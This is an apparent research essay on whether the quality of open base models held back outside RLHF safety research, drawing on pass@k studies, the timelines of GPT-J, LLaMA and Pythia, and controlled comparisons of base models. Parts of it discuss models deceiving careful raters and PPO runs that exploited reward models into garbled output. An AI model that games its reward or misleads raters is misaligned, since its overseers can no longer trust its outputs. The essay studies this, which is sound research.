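Safety research often studies bad behaviours, and these also require capability. To flatter a user with more than "great question", a model has to infer what the user believes and write something that agrees with it. To mislead a careful rater, it has to produce an error that the rater will miss. Training cannot reward either behaviour until the model occasionally produces it, so if researchers find no deception in a weak model, the reason may only be that the model was incapable of it.

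Other failures need hardly any skill. Any model can pad its answers or agree with an opinion stated in the prompt. Weak models might be convenient for studying how training exploits a reward model, since a poor reward model has more errors to exploit.

### Whether reinforcement learning can build new skills

The formula describes the optimum for one value of β and one fixed starting model, but training in stages can go further. Suppose a researcher trains to the optimum with β = 0.2, then repeats the process using the result as the new starting model. Each round multiplies the odds by 148. After three rounds, a one-in-a-million answer has a probability of about 77%, the same as after a single run with β a third as large. Many long reasoning runs, including those of Khatri and colleagues, have no KL penalty.

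The formula also treats each prompt separately, while a real network uses the same parameters for all of them. Training on problems the model sometimes solves can therefore improve its chances on problems it has never solved, which then become useful to train on.

Researchers disagree about how much this happens. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming. The standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent, it should raise pass@1 but barely change pass@k when k is large.

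Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that, across several model families, trained models did better than their base models with few tries but worse with many. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. A KL penalty can't explain the fall, because the run had none, and adding a small one lowered pass@128 further.

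With so many tries, the base model could get some answers right by luck. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind its correct answers to 25 hard grade-school problems, and for 24 of them at least one answer had valid reasoning. They also argue that the trained model's solutions were already probable under the base model, but the evidence for this is thinner because it comes from two competition problems.

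In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tried to settle the question by controlling all the data their models were trained on. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on synthetic arithmetic problems that took 2 to 10 operations. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. When they used reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, pass@128 rose on those problems and also on ones with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost always failed.

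Another experiment varied how much of the pretraining data set its problems in a particular kind of story, using only the simplest problems for that kind. When the share was zero or 0.1%, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the model's skills to that kind of story. At 1%, the transfer succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found both patterns in much larger models. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and a 12-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family on mathematics. Most often, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues had reported. On a planning task called BoxNet, however, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

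They also sorted the solutions by strategy. Of the trained Qwen model's answers, 12.7% used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. For one programming question, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 trained answers used a binary search.

Sixteen samples are too few to show that this is a new skill. A strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time is missing from 16 samples 44% of the time. Cheng and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that changing the frequencies of existing strategies is enough to widen or narrow pass@k. If the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries, it has about a 10% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 tries. If training raises the rate to one in 500, that chance becomes 87%, and the problem will probably move from unsolved to solved without any new strategy.

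Part of the disagreement is about what "already in the base model" means. A language model gives practically every string of text some tiny probability, and Yue and colleagues concede that random text would contain the right reasoning after astronomically many tries. A researcher choosing a model to download only needs to know whether it produces good answers within a practical number of samples.

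### A different threshold for each task

A small experiment in *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows how sharp the threshold can be. The task used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Qu taught small models each operation separately, then used reinforcement learning to train them on sequences of two to four operations, rewarding them only if every step was right.

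Qwen3-1.7B performed each operation perfectly but solved none of the 150 test sequences in 64 tries each, and it still solved none after reinforcement learning. When it was first given 100 worked examples of combined operations, reinforcement learning raised its score from 6.4% to 45.2%. With 300 examples, the score rose from 75.1% to 98.8%.

A Gemma model with a billion parameters also started with no successes on the test sequences, yet it reached 47.6% without any worked examples of combinations. Qu found in the training logs that the model had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries, which was apparently enough to start from.

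Worked examples can also move larger models past a threshold. In each round of training, Cai and colleagues chose 20 problems at the edge of what the model could solve, fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions, and then ran reinforcement learning. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This weakens the claim that open releases were necessary, since a group with access to a stronger model's answers can sometimes use a weaker base model.

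The training method matters as well. Khatri and colleagues raised the estimated maximum share of problems an 8-billion-parameter model could solve from 52% to 61% by computing the network's final layer at higher numerical precision. A larger model also had a higher estimated maximum. If an outside group gets a poor result, the cause could therefore be the base model or the training method, and it may be hard to tell which.

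The theory predicts a separate threshold for each task and behaviour, which also depends on the number of samples, the reward model and the method. In Huang and colleagues' PPO run, which used a million summaries, a behaviour that occurs in one answer in 10,000 would appear about a hundred times if training did not change its frequency. A behaviour that occurs in one answer in a million would appear about once, which gives the model very little to learn from.

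If this is right, better open base models should have made RLHF safety research possible outside AI labs one topic at a time. Models like Pythia would have been good enough for work on summary quality, padding or simple exploits of a reward model. To study how training teaches a model to fool a skilled rater, outside researchers would have had to wait for an open base model that could occasionally fool one.

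## What outside researchers could do before and after each open release

If a lack of good base models was the main obstacle for outside researchers, they should have taken up RLHF soon after each good open release, and releases that raised quality should have mattered more than those that only made research more convenient. The releases from 2019 to 2026 are a natural experiment that allows a rough check of both predictions.

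### Open base models before LLaMA

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, starting with the weaker versions, because it worried about misuse. It then offered GPT-3 only through its own platform. Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence* treats both decisions as trials of new ways to share research that might harm society. The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, and the largest of Google's publicly released T5 text models has 11 billion.

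EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. Most early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, *EleutherAI*, 2022). The group released GPT-Neo (up to 2.7 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) in 2021 and GPT-NeoX (20 billion) in early 2022. Each was the largest public English-language model of its type at the time, excluding an 11-billion-parameter model that did worse than much smaller ones. Meta released OPT in May 2022, and BigScience, a large research collaboration, released BLOOM in July.

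EleutherAI defended these releases partly on safety grounds. *Why Release a Large Language Model* argues that some important safety research requires access to large pretrained models, and that people with few resources should be able to do it easily. Studying what happens inside a network requires the weights, and some abilities worth studying only appear in larger models. EleutherAI also thought that withholding its models would protect nobody, because the GPT-3 paper had already shown how simple the method was and several well-funded groups were copying it. It would not have released a model with a quadrillion parameters, since nobody could know what such a system might do. The piece discusses safety research in general and does not mention RLHF.

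GPT-J should have been enough to get started on RLHF. OpenAI's 2020 paper *Learning to summarize with human feedback* used human comparisons to train models to summarise Reddit posts, mainly with models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. OpenAI also published the comparisons, so from June 2021 outsiders had both the labels and a base model of about the right size. But the first public write-up of the full RLHF process on GPT-J didn't appear until January 2023, 19 months later.

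A shortage of base models doesn't explain that wait well. EleutherAI had the model, donated computing and members who cared about alignment, but it didn't set up CarperAI, its lab for RLHF, until 2022. Perhaps few people outside the companies saw the point of RLHF before OpenAI published its InstructGPT results early that year. GPT-J may also have been good enough to summarise Reddit posts but too weak for the general assistants that people wanted to study.

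### What people did with small models

Some outsiders had been doing feedback training on a small scale all along. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-2 on human preferences in 2019, and Leandro von Werra's trl library re-implemented that work for the simple task of writing text with a positive sentiment. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) went further, presenting a library called RL4LMs and testing it on seven tasks. They trained a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and used a 220-million-parameter T5 for the other six tasks, which included summarising news and translating into German.

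Most of these runs used an automatic score as the reward, not a model of human preferences, but they still produced a failure that safety researchers care about. PPO with the KL penalty produced film reviews with an average sentiment score of 0.60. Without the penalty, the score rose to 0.84 but the text became less natural. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts it, rose from 33.8 to 41.9. Almost any university could afford to run this experiment.

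Ramamurthy and colleagues also ran the full RLHF process with human raters, on a task that asks for a sensible sentence containing a given set of words. They collected 417 comparisons, with three crowdworkers judging each pair, and trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 as the reward model. Raters then preferred sentences from the model trained with this reward 682 times, against 587 times for a model trained with an automatic metric. Excluding ties, that is a win rate of about 54%, a real but small gain.

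Weak base models did cause trouble. On two tasks that T5 could hardly do at the start, reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning taught the model to repeat parts of its input. But Ramamurthy and colleagues blamed the field's slow progress on the lack of open benchmarks and code. They added that they could not compare their results with InstructGPT's because OpenAI's dataset was private.

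Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) didn't need an open base model for *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* because they trained their own 124-million-parameter models from scratch. Training on 3.32 billion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10^18 FLOP, or one five-thousandth of the compute for Pythia-6.9B. They used an automatic classifier to rate the toxicity of every sentence in the training text, then put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence according to its rating. To get clean text from the trained model, they prompted it with the "good" marker.

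Pretraining on marked text cut the average toxicity of the model's output from 0.0141 to 0.0011 on the classifier's 0-to-1 scale. Ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on marked text worked much less well, even when the fine-tuning used 1.6 billion tokens, about half of the total. The result bears on whether safety training should let a model learn bad behaviour and then try to remove it. It also counts against the strict claim that useful experiments require a capable open base model.

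This is fairly weak evidence, though, because the study covered only toxic language, leaked personal information and untidy Python code, all of which software can detect in text without analysing its meaning. Some of the team also worked at Anthropic, so this was only partly outside research.

### CarperAI's plan for a better base model

In October 2022 CarperAI released trlX, a library for running RLHF on models with billions of parameters. A week later it announced a plan to train and publish a large language model that follows instructions. EleutherAI and a startup called Multi would train the model, the companies Scale and Humanloop would help collect human feedback, and Hugging Face would host the result. CarperAI said it was doing this because companies had either kept such models behind APIs or not released them, which made them less useful to academics, hobbyists and small firms.

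The plan called for a "chinchilla-optimal" base model. DeepMind's Chinchilla work had found that, for a fixed amount of compute, training on roughly 20 tokens per parameter gives the best results. OPT-175B was trained on fewer than two, which is a large part of why the biggest open models of 2022 were worse than their size suggested. LLaMA-65B would later be trained on about 21 tokens per parameter.

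The plan is useful evidence because it came before both ChatGPT and LLaMA, so hindsight could not have shaped it. People who already had RLHF code and several open base models still thought they needed a better base model and two data companies.

While that project was under way, other people used trlX on the models that already existed. Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, a tutorial from January 2023, covers all three steps on GPT-J with OpenAI's summarisation data. After PPO, the summaries overlapped less with human-written ones than they had after supervised fine-tuning, as OpenAI had also found. The tutorial left readers to decide which summaries were better, so it showed that the procedure ran but not that people liked the result.

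Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023), in *trlX*, later collected human judgements of GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Pythia models. On summaries, raters preferred the PPO model to the supervised model of the same size more than 70% of the time at 6 and 20 billion parameters. In conversations from a public Anthropic dataset, they preferred the PPO model at least 60% of the time at every size, even at 160 million parameters. Skipping supervised fine-tuning worked only for the models with about 6 and 20 billion parameters.

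Those runs without supervised fine-tuning helped to explain the alignment tax, the term researchers use for drops in benchmark scores like the one OpenAI saw with InstructGPT. Havrilla and colleagues found that Pythia-6.9B answered 15.1% of the questions on a trivia test correctly before any fine-tuning, 2.7% after supervised fine-tuning, and 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning followed by PPO. When they applied PPO directly to the base model, it scored 14.9%. At least in these models, then, most of the tax came from training on the example answers and not from the reinforcement learning. Researchers didn't need LLaMA to find this out, because GPT-NeoX, which had been public since early 2022, showed the same pattern.

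Like Ramamurthy and colleagues, they wrote that a lack of open training frameworks and datasets had held back academic work on RLHF. They didn't list base models among the things missing, but they were introducing a new framework, so they had a reason to emphasise frameworks.

### LLaMA and the spring of 2023

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. Touvron and colleagues reported that the 65-billion-parameter version was competitive with Chinchilla and with Google's largest PaLM model, which has 540 billion parameters. They hoped that outside researchers would use the models to work on robustness, toxicity and bias.

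Less than three weeks after LLaMA's release, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford built a well-known model, *Alpaca*, on top of it. They started from 175 instructions with human-written answers and gave samples of these to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which generated 52,000 new instructions and answers for less than $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them took three hours on eight A100s and cost less than $100.

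Five of the students then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. With 179 comparisons, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so the models could still have differed modestly. All the questions were single requests with no follow-up. Taori and colleagues noted that Alpaca made up facts more often than text-davinci-003 did.

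Stanford's Alpaca team gave the clearest statement from the time of what academic groups had been missing, which was "a strong pretrained language model and high-quality instruction-following data". LLaMA had just supplied the model, and the team generated the data with OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

This is weaker support for the claim about RLHF than it looks. Alpaca's training stopped at supervised fine-tuning. The group got around the data problem by copying a closed model that OpenAI had itself trained with PPO, so some of the effect of RLHF may have reached Alpaca second-hand. They also didn't train an older open model on the same 52,000 examples, which would have shown how much of the success was due to LLaMA. One of their questions for future work was which properties a base model needs. (Several of the same people added preference training later that year, in AlpacaFarm.)

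A better example is StableVicuna, which Stability AI announced at the end of April, nine weeks after LLaMA, as the first large open-source chatbot to use RLHF. It started from Vicuna, a version of LLaMA-13B that other researchers had fine-tuned on conversations. Stability AI fine-tuned it again on example answers, trained a reward model and ran PPO with trlX. The roughly 517,000 preference comparisons came from three public collections: 348,718 from Stanford, 160,800 from Anthropic and 7,213 from the volunteer project Open Assistant.

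Duy Phung, who trained StableVicuna, had also worked on trlX. Phung had working RLHF code and a 20-billion-parameter model from CarperAI's parent organisation, but chose a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA instead. This choice is probably the best evidence that LLaMA's quality mattered to people doing RLHF. But it only shows a preference, since a company that wants to show off a chatbot will use the best base model it can get, whether or not an older one would have worked. Stability AI credited the new datasets and trlX, and said that most open chatbots had skipped RLHF because it was complicated.

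### Pythia, which was more open but no better

Unlike LLaMA, Pythia (released in April 2023) gave researchers much more control without giving them a stronger model. Biderman and colleagues prioritized consistency across sizes over performance, and their models did about as well on standard tests as OPT and BLOOM models of the same size.

The extra control made new experiments possible. Biderman and colleagues took a late snapshot of a model and repeated the last 7% or 21% of its training with most pronouns changed to feminine ones, which reduced gender bias on their test. Such an experiment requires the training data in its original order and a snapshot from the right point in training. Earlier families had at most 30 snapshots for some of their models, compared with Pythia's 154.

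Huang and colleagues used Pythia to reproduce OpenAI's summarisation results in March 2024, three and a half years after OpenAI's paper. Base models good enough for the same study had been available for almost two of those years. OPT models with the same architecture as the two larger Pythia models in the study, about the same size and similar test results had been public since May 2022. Huang and colleagues list more than 20 implementation details that they had to get right, which suggests that the delay was due to the difficulty of implementing RLHF rather than a lack of good base models.

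### Releases since mid-2023

Developers soon began releasing better open base models regularly. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) dates Llama 2 to July 2023 and Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral, to that September. Llama 2 came as both base models and chat models, so researchers could compare the two without training anything. Llama 3 followed in April 2024, Llama 3.1 in July and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in September.

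Fully open models were slower to arrive. The next on Lambert's list after Pythia is OLMo, which he helped build at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI and which was released in February 2024. In November 2024 the institute published Tülu 3, a recipe for turning a base model into an assistant, with its data and code. The institute first applied the recipe to Llama 3.1, even though its own OLMo was far more open. Here, people whose main interest was research made the same choice as StableVicuna's developers.

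| Base model | Released | Largest version | Early feedback training outside the big labs | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5B | trl library, positive sentiment | About a year at most |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6B | Summaries, Weights & Biases | 19 months |
| OPT | May 2022 | 175B | Speed tests of PPO, Havrilla and colleagues | 19 months |
| LLaMA | February 2023 | 65B | StableVicuna, Stability AI | 2 months |
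| Pythia | April 2023 | 12B | Summaries and conversations, Havrilla and colleagues | 8 months |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 405B | Tülu 3 | 4 months |

The delays are measured to the date of publication, and some of the work must have started much earlier. There may also be earlier projects that attracted less attention. Even so, it is fairly clear that people took a long time to use the models of 2021 and 2022 for RLHF and very little time to use LLaMA.

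The supply of open-weight models has since moved to China. Lambert's list of key open-weight releases includes no Chinese models among the four from 2023, but two of the four from 2024, five of the six from 2025 and all four from 2026. The recent ones include Moonshot's Kimi K3 and several of Z.ai's GLM models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, also notes that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, and wants the US government to pay for American ones. Hedlin cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks in July 2026.

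Lambert also lists the open-weight models that researchers use most, and all of them come from Meta or Alibaba: OPT and three generations of Llama, then Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. Outside research has therefore depended heavily on the business decisions of two companies. The list doesn't count papers, so it can't show how much RLHF safety research each model supported. Individual studies tend to follow the releases. Santacroce and colleagues used the first LLaMA in 2023, Noukhovitch and colleagues used LLaMA 3.1 in 2024, and Cheng and colleagues used Qwen3 in 2026.

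### Why the timing proves so little

The table doesn't show that LLaMA caused all the changes after February 2023, because many other things changed in the same few months. RL4LMs and trlX appeared in October 2022 and ChatGPT at the end of November. By the end of April 2023, researchers also had the Stanford and Open Assistant preference data and DeepSpeed Chat, a Microsoft library for RLHF.

Of these, ChatGPT's effect is the hardest to separate from LLaMA's. The GPT-J tutorial from Weights & Biases opens by saying that ChatGPT had made RLHF a hot topic, and Stability AI begins its announcement with ChatGPT and other popular chatbots. ChatGPT gave researchers who had ignored RLHF in 2021 a reason to learn it, and some would have done so with whatever base model was available.

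By January 2023, before LLaMA was released, there was enough interest, a library and data for RLHF on GPT-J, a 2021 model. This is limited evidence, but a lack of base models was probably not what had held back RLHF for summarisation. The choice of LLaMA for StableVicuna suggests that it did hold back chatbots, although new conversation datasets arrived at about the same time and could explain part of the change.

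Release dates are not random either. Companies are more likely to publish a model when many people want one, and the same demand brings researchers into the field. The timing of the first project after each release also reflects how fast the quickest group worked, which can be very different from what a typical university group could do. Counting papers by base model would avoid that problem, but it still wouldn't show whether a release made the research possible, because researchers who used LLaMA might have used OPT if LLaMA had never come out.

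### What a better base model changed inside a lab

Looking inside a company can help separate the base model from other possible obstacles, because researchers there already had the data, code, computing power and experience. If their safety work still failed for lack of a good enough model, the base model was the obstacle.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, described something like this in early 2023. Christiano said most follow-up work to RLHF had not gone well on GPT-3 and seemed to start working only later. That work included debate, in which models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, and decomposition, which breaks a hard question into parts a person can check. Christiano had expected both to become interesting with models the size of Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and had been wrong by about two orders of magnitude.

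Curie probably had about 6.7 billion parameters, roughly as many as GPT-J. On this account, an outside group that tried debate on GPT-J in 2021 would have been short by a factor of 100. Christiano didn't specify whether that meant parameters or training compute. If it meant compute, and Curie was trained on 300 billion tokens like the rest of the GPT-3 series, the threshold is about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. GPT-3 used about a quarter of that and LLaMA-65B a little under half. The largest Qwen2.5 model, with 72 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, used more than six times as much. These figures are rough, since better data can make up for less compute, but they suggest that outsiders couldn't do this kind of research when LLaMA was released, but could from about 2024.

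This is one person's recollection, from an argument about whether RLHF research had sped up AI development. It is more believable because it was partly self-critical. Christiano took it as a reason to think some of the early work could have waited and researchers could have spent the time on methods that work with smaller models.

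## Experiments that keep the recipe and change the base model

Christiano's recollection is suggestive, but a controlled comparison would be better evidence. Researchers can run the same training on the same data with base models of different quality and see how the results change. If weak base models were holding outsiders back, the recipe should fail or give misleading results on weak models and work on stronger ones.

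Few experiments that swap the base model change only one thing. Base models differ in size, in the number of pretraining tokens and in the mix of text in those tokens, and all of these affect how well a model predicts text. The difference between size and token count matters to anyone funding an open base model, because extra parameters make every later experiment more expensive, while extra pretraining tokens add only to the developer's bill.

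### One recipe on three sizes of Pythia

The summarisation study by Huang and colleagues is the cleanest test of the effect of model size that uses real human preference data. It was the first open reproduction of OpenAI's finding that larger models gave better results. Its three Pythia models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, share their pretraining data, so they differ in little besides size.

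All three sizes also used the same feedback-training data and a single learning rate, the setting that controls how far each update moves the parameters, whereas OpenAI had searched for a good learning rate separately at each stage of training. Four seeds per size made twelve complete runs.

Larger models did better at every stage. Their summaries overlapped more with the human-written ones after supervised fine-tuning, and their reward models were more accurate.

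| | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model agrees with human raters | 62.8% | 66.9% | 68.9% |
| Reward model agrees with GPT-3.5 | about 40% | 73% | 77% |
| PPO runs that collapsed | 2 of 4 | none reported | none reported |

The accuracies averaged in the first row vary a lot between batches of comparisons. On one batch, the 1B reward model was right 50.8% of the time, which is about chance, while the 6.9B model was right 65.3% of the time. On another batch, the 1B model did better, with 77.1% against 74.5%.

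The 40% in the second row is strange because it is below the 50% that random guessing would give, although the same reward model agreed with people 63% of the time. Huang and colleagues took it to mean that the 1B model had learned different preferences from GPT-3.5's, but they didn't investigate further, so the human comparisons are safer to rely on.

Huang and colleagues also used GPT-3.5 to judge the finished models. It preferred summaries from the best 6.9B model to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The 2.8B and 6.9B models both beat a 1.3B model OpenAI had released from its own study. PPO made the summaries longer, and GPT-3.5 tended to favour longer ones, but the PPO models still beat the supervised models when the summaries were of similar length.

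Huang and colleagues also checked how much the training had changed the model. For each token in a trained 1B model's summary, they checked whether the base model would have ranked it first. For most tokens it would have, and the differences were mainly at the beginning and end of the summary. They concluded that the ability to summarise arguably comes mostly from pretraining, as one would expect if RLHF reweights the starting model's answers.

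### Why two of the small runs collapsed

In two of the four 1B runs, PPO moved the model far from its starting point, to KL divergences of about 50 and 85. The resulting summaries ran words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". GPT-3.5 preferred them to the human-written summaries less than 20% of the time.

These two runs succeeded on the objective that PPO was maximising. At a β of 0.05, KL divergences of 50 and 85 subtracted 2.5 and 4.25 points, and the reward model scored the garbled text highly enough to make up for that. This is reward overoptimisation, which the KL penalty was too small to stop.

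The collapse looks like a threshold effect because the reward models' accuracy rose by only four percentage points between 1B and 2.8B, while the outcomes changed sharply. A reward model either has a mistake that PPO can exploit or it doesn't, and once PPO has found one, every update pushes the model being trained further towards it. A slightly better reward model may score the garbled text low enough that training never moves that way. An outside group that could only use the 1B model might have concluded that PPO fails half the time, while a group with the 2.8B model might never have seen it fail.

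Twelve runs is a small sample, however. If model size had no effect on which two runs collapsed, there would still be a 9% chance that both were 1B runs.

Even if the pattern is real, the base model may not be the direct cause. The reward model grew along with the model it was training, so the 1B runs combined the weakest model with the weakest reward model. Training a 1B model against the 6.9B reward model would separate the two effects, but Huang and colleagues don't report that experiment. The shared learning rate may also have been wrong for the 1B model. OpenAI got good summaries from a model of nearly the same size after tuning its settings. PPO had also worked on conversations with a 160-million-parameter model in the trlX experiments, so a billion parameters can't be a general minimum for RLHF.

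*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gives some support to the idea that the reward model was at fault. The Anthropic team split its preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then ran reinforcement learning against one reward model and used the other to check whether the improvement was real. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first gave higher scores than the second. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. Models of various sizes trained against 52-billion-parameter reward models gave similar results.

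If so, an outside group with little hardware could perhaps train a small model safely by borrowing a large reward model. Someone would still have to release a large base model to build that reward model from.

### What RLHF costs a small model

Bai and colleagues also measured how training models to be helpful and harmless changed their average accuracy on seven standard tests of knowledge and language understanding. Small models got worse, which the researchers called a severe "alignment tax". The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved when the prompt had no worked examples and stayed about the same when it included some.

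A similar split appeared on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. RLHF improved the scores of large models, and the improvement grew with model size. A researcher with only small models might therefore have reported that RLHF makes models less capable and does little to improve their truthfulness. Bai and colleagues warn in a footnote that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

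The preference data is another possible reason, besides size. Most of it came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the small models learned from comparisons between answers they would rarely have written themselves.

The result also fits poorly with the trlX experiments, where supervised fine-tuning caused most of the alignment tax on Pythia-6.9B. Anthropic had no such stage (it used a method closer to giving the model a standing prompt), yet its small models' scores still fell. The two projects used different tests and data, which may explain the disagreement. The alignment tax at a given model size probably depends on the training recipe as well as the base model.

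### Better pretraining at the same size

By 2023, outsiders could compare open base models of the same size that had received very different amounts of pretraining. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) combined seven public collections of instructions and answers, some written by people and some by OpenAI's models. They fine-tuned four base models with about 7 billion parameters each on this mixture. They used only supervised fine-tuning because they found that open resources for reinforcement learning were still rare.

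| Base model | Pretraining tokens | Knowledge questions | Grade-school maths | Preferred to text-davinci-003 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 180 billion | 32.6% | 13.5% | 25.9% | 22.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 300 billion | 34.8% | 16.0% | 23.5% | 26.2 |
| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 44.8% | 25.0% | 48.6% | 38.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 49.2% | 37.0% | 57.3% | 45.7 |

With GPT-4 judging which response was better, assistants built on Pythia or OPT lost to text-davinci-003 about three times in four, while the one built on LLaMA was nearly even with it. Stanford's Alpaca team had left out a similar comparison, showing what the older open models could do with the same kind of data. For general assistants, LLaMA was a better starting point than the models outsiders had before, and the improvement was not due to its size.

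Wang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the number of pretraining tokens. That is plausible, but the four models were also trained on different text. Pythia's training data included a lot of code, for example, and after fine-tuning, Pythia scored 20.9% on a programming test, compared with 8.9% for OPT.

Their results for larger models allow a rough comparison between adding pretraining tokens and increasing model size. LLaMA-13B, pretrained on 1 trillion tokens, averaged 45.2 after the same fine-tuning, almost the same as Llama 2 7B, which was pretrained on 2 trillion. Both took about 8 × 10^22 FLOP to pretrain. The smaller model is more useful to outside researchers because each experiment on it costs roughly half as much.

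A base model's test scores don't always show these differences. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA 7B solved 10% of the grade-school maths problems and Llama 2 7B solved 12%. After fine-tuning, they solved 25% and 37%.

The instruction data also mattered. When Wang and colleagues kept LLaMA-13B fixed and varied the data, the average score ranged from 20.9 with the worst collection to 45.2 with the full mixture, a difference about as large as the one between OPT and Llama 2.

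Fine-tuning data made more difference than model size in a safety test by Wang and colleagues, who prompted models to produce hate speech and measured how often they did. LLaMA did so 85.4% of the time at 7 billion parameters and 82.6% at 13 billion. Fine-tuning on answers from GPT-4 cut these rates to 3.9% and 1.2%. Fine-tuning on the human-written mixture left them at 51.8% and 76.9%, so the larger model did worse. A group studying toxic language in 2023 would have gained more from better training answers than from a base model twice the size.

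### More imitation data or a better base model

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues asked whether open models needed more training data or better base models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on ChatGPT's answers, varying the data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

About 70 crowdworkers then compared the imitation models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's. They rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Adding more imitation data barely changed the ratings, while using a larger base model raised them. On tests of factual knowledge, programming and general problem solving, more imitation data didn't improve scores and sometimes lowered them, but a larger base model helped. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that building better base models was the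 most useful way to improve open models.

This is one of the strongest statements in favour of the claim about base models, but the experiment supports a narrower one. GPT-2 and LLaMA differ in size, pretraining tokens and data mix, and Gudibande and colleagues say in a footnote that they used size as a stand-in for quality. Only the two LLaMA models can be compared cleanly, because both were pretrained on 1 trillion tokens of the same mix. On questions people had typed into a search engine, LLaMA-7B got 17% right and LLaMA-13B got 20%. Fine-tuning on 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers of the same kind raised the 7B model to 22%, above the 13B model without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on broad conversational data lowered both models' scores.

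Targeted data can therefore help more than doubling the model's size on one narrow task, but not across everything a chatbot might have to answer, at least in the amounts tested. The models also copied ChatGPT's caution about toxic content along with its style, without any improvement in the base model.

These experiments all used supervised fine-tuning. Gudibande and colleagues mention that using ChatGPT to give feedback for RLHF might work better, but they did not test it.

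### A small trained model against a large untrained one

Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. This is the standard counterexample to the view that the base model is what counts, because it shows that training can outweigh a large difference in size.

But the comparison changes both the base model and the training, so it doesn't show how the same training would work on different bases. It also puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because raters judged how well the answers served people's requests and GPT-3 had no training in answering them. When Ouyang and colleagues also trained the full-size model, raters preferred its answers to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt contained a few examples of the task, which suggests that part of GPT-3's disadvantage was only a matter of format.

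The small model had help from a larger one, too, since its reward model was more than four times its size.

On some tasks, training did not supply an ability that the base model lacked. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether models could remove offensive words from a sentence by following written feedback. The two smallest GPT-3 models, with about 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, succeeded about 1% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter model succeeded 8.7% of the time and the 175-billion-parameter model 38.5%. The InstructGPT versions, from smallest to largest, scored 1.6%, 2.5%, 5.4% and 35.6%, so instruction training hardly helped at any size.

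This task is simple by current standards, but it resembles methods in which a model revises its work after criticism. In 2022, an outsider with a 1.3-billion-parameter model could have studied pleasant answers but would have learned little about how models respond to written correction. The weak result at 6.7 billion parameters also fits Christiano's account of trying more ambitious methods on models of that size.

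### Reproducing DeepSeek-R1-Zero on small models

In January 2025 DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without supervised fine-tuning first. The rewards came from automatic checks, mostly of whether an answer was correct. Other groups reproduced the method within days on much smaller models. These experiments can't test the effect of a weak reward model, because they don't use a reward model, but they are a good test of whether the base model can produce answers that earn a reward.

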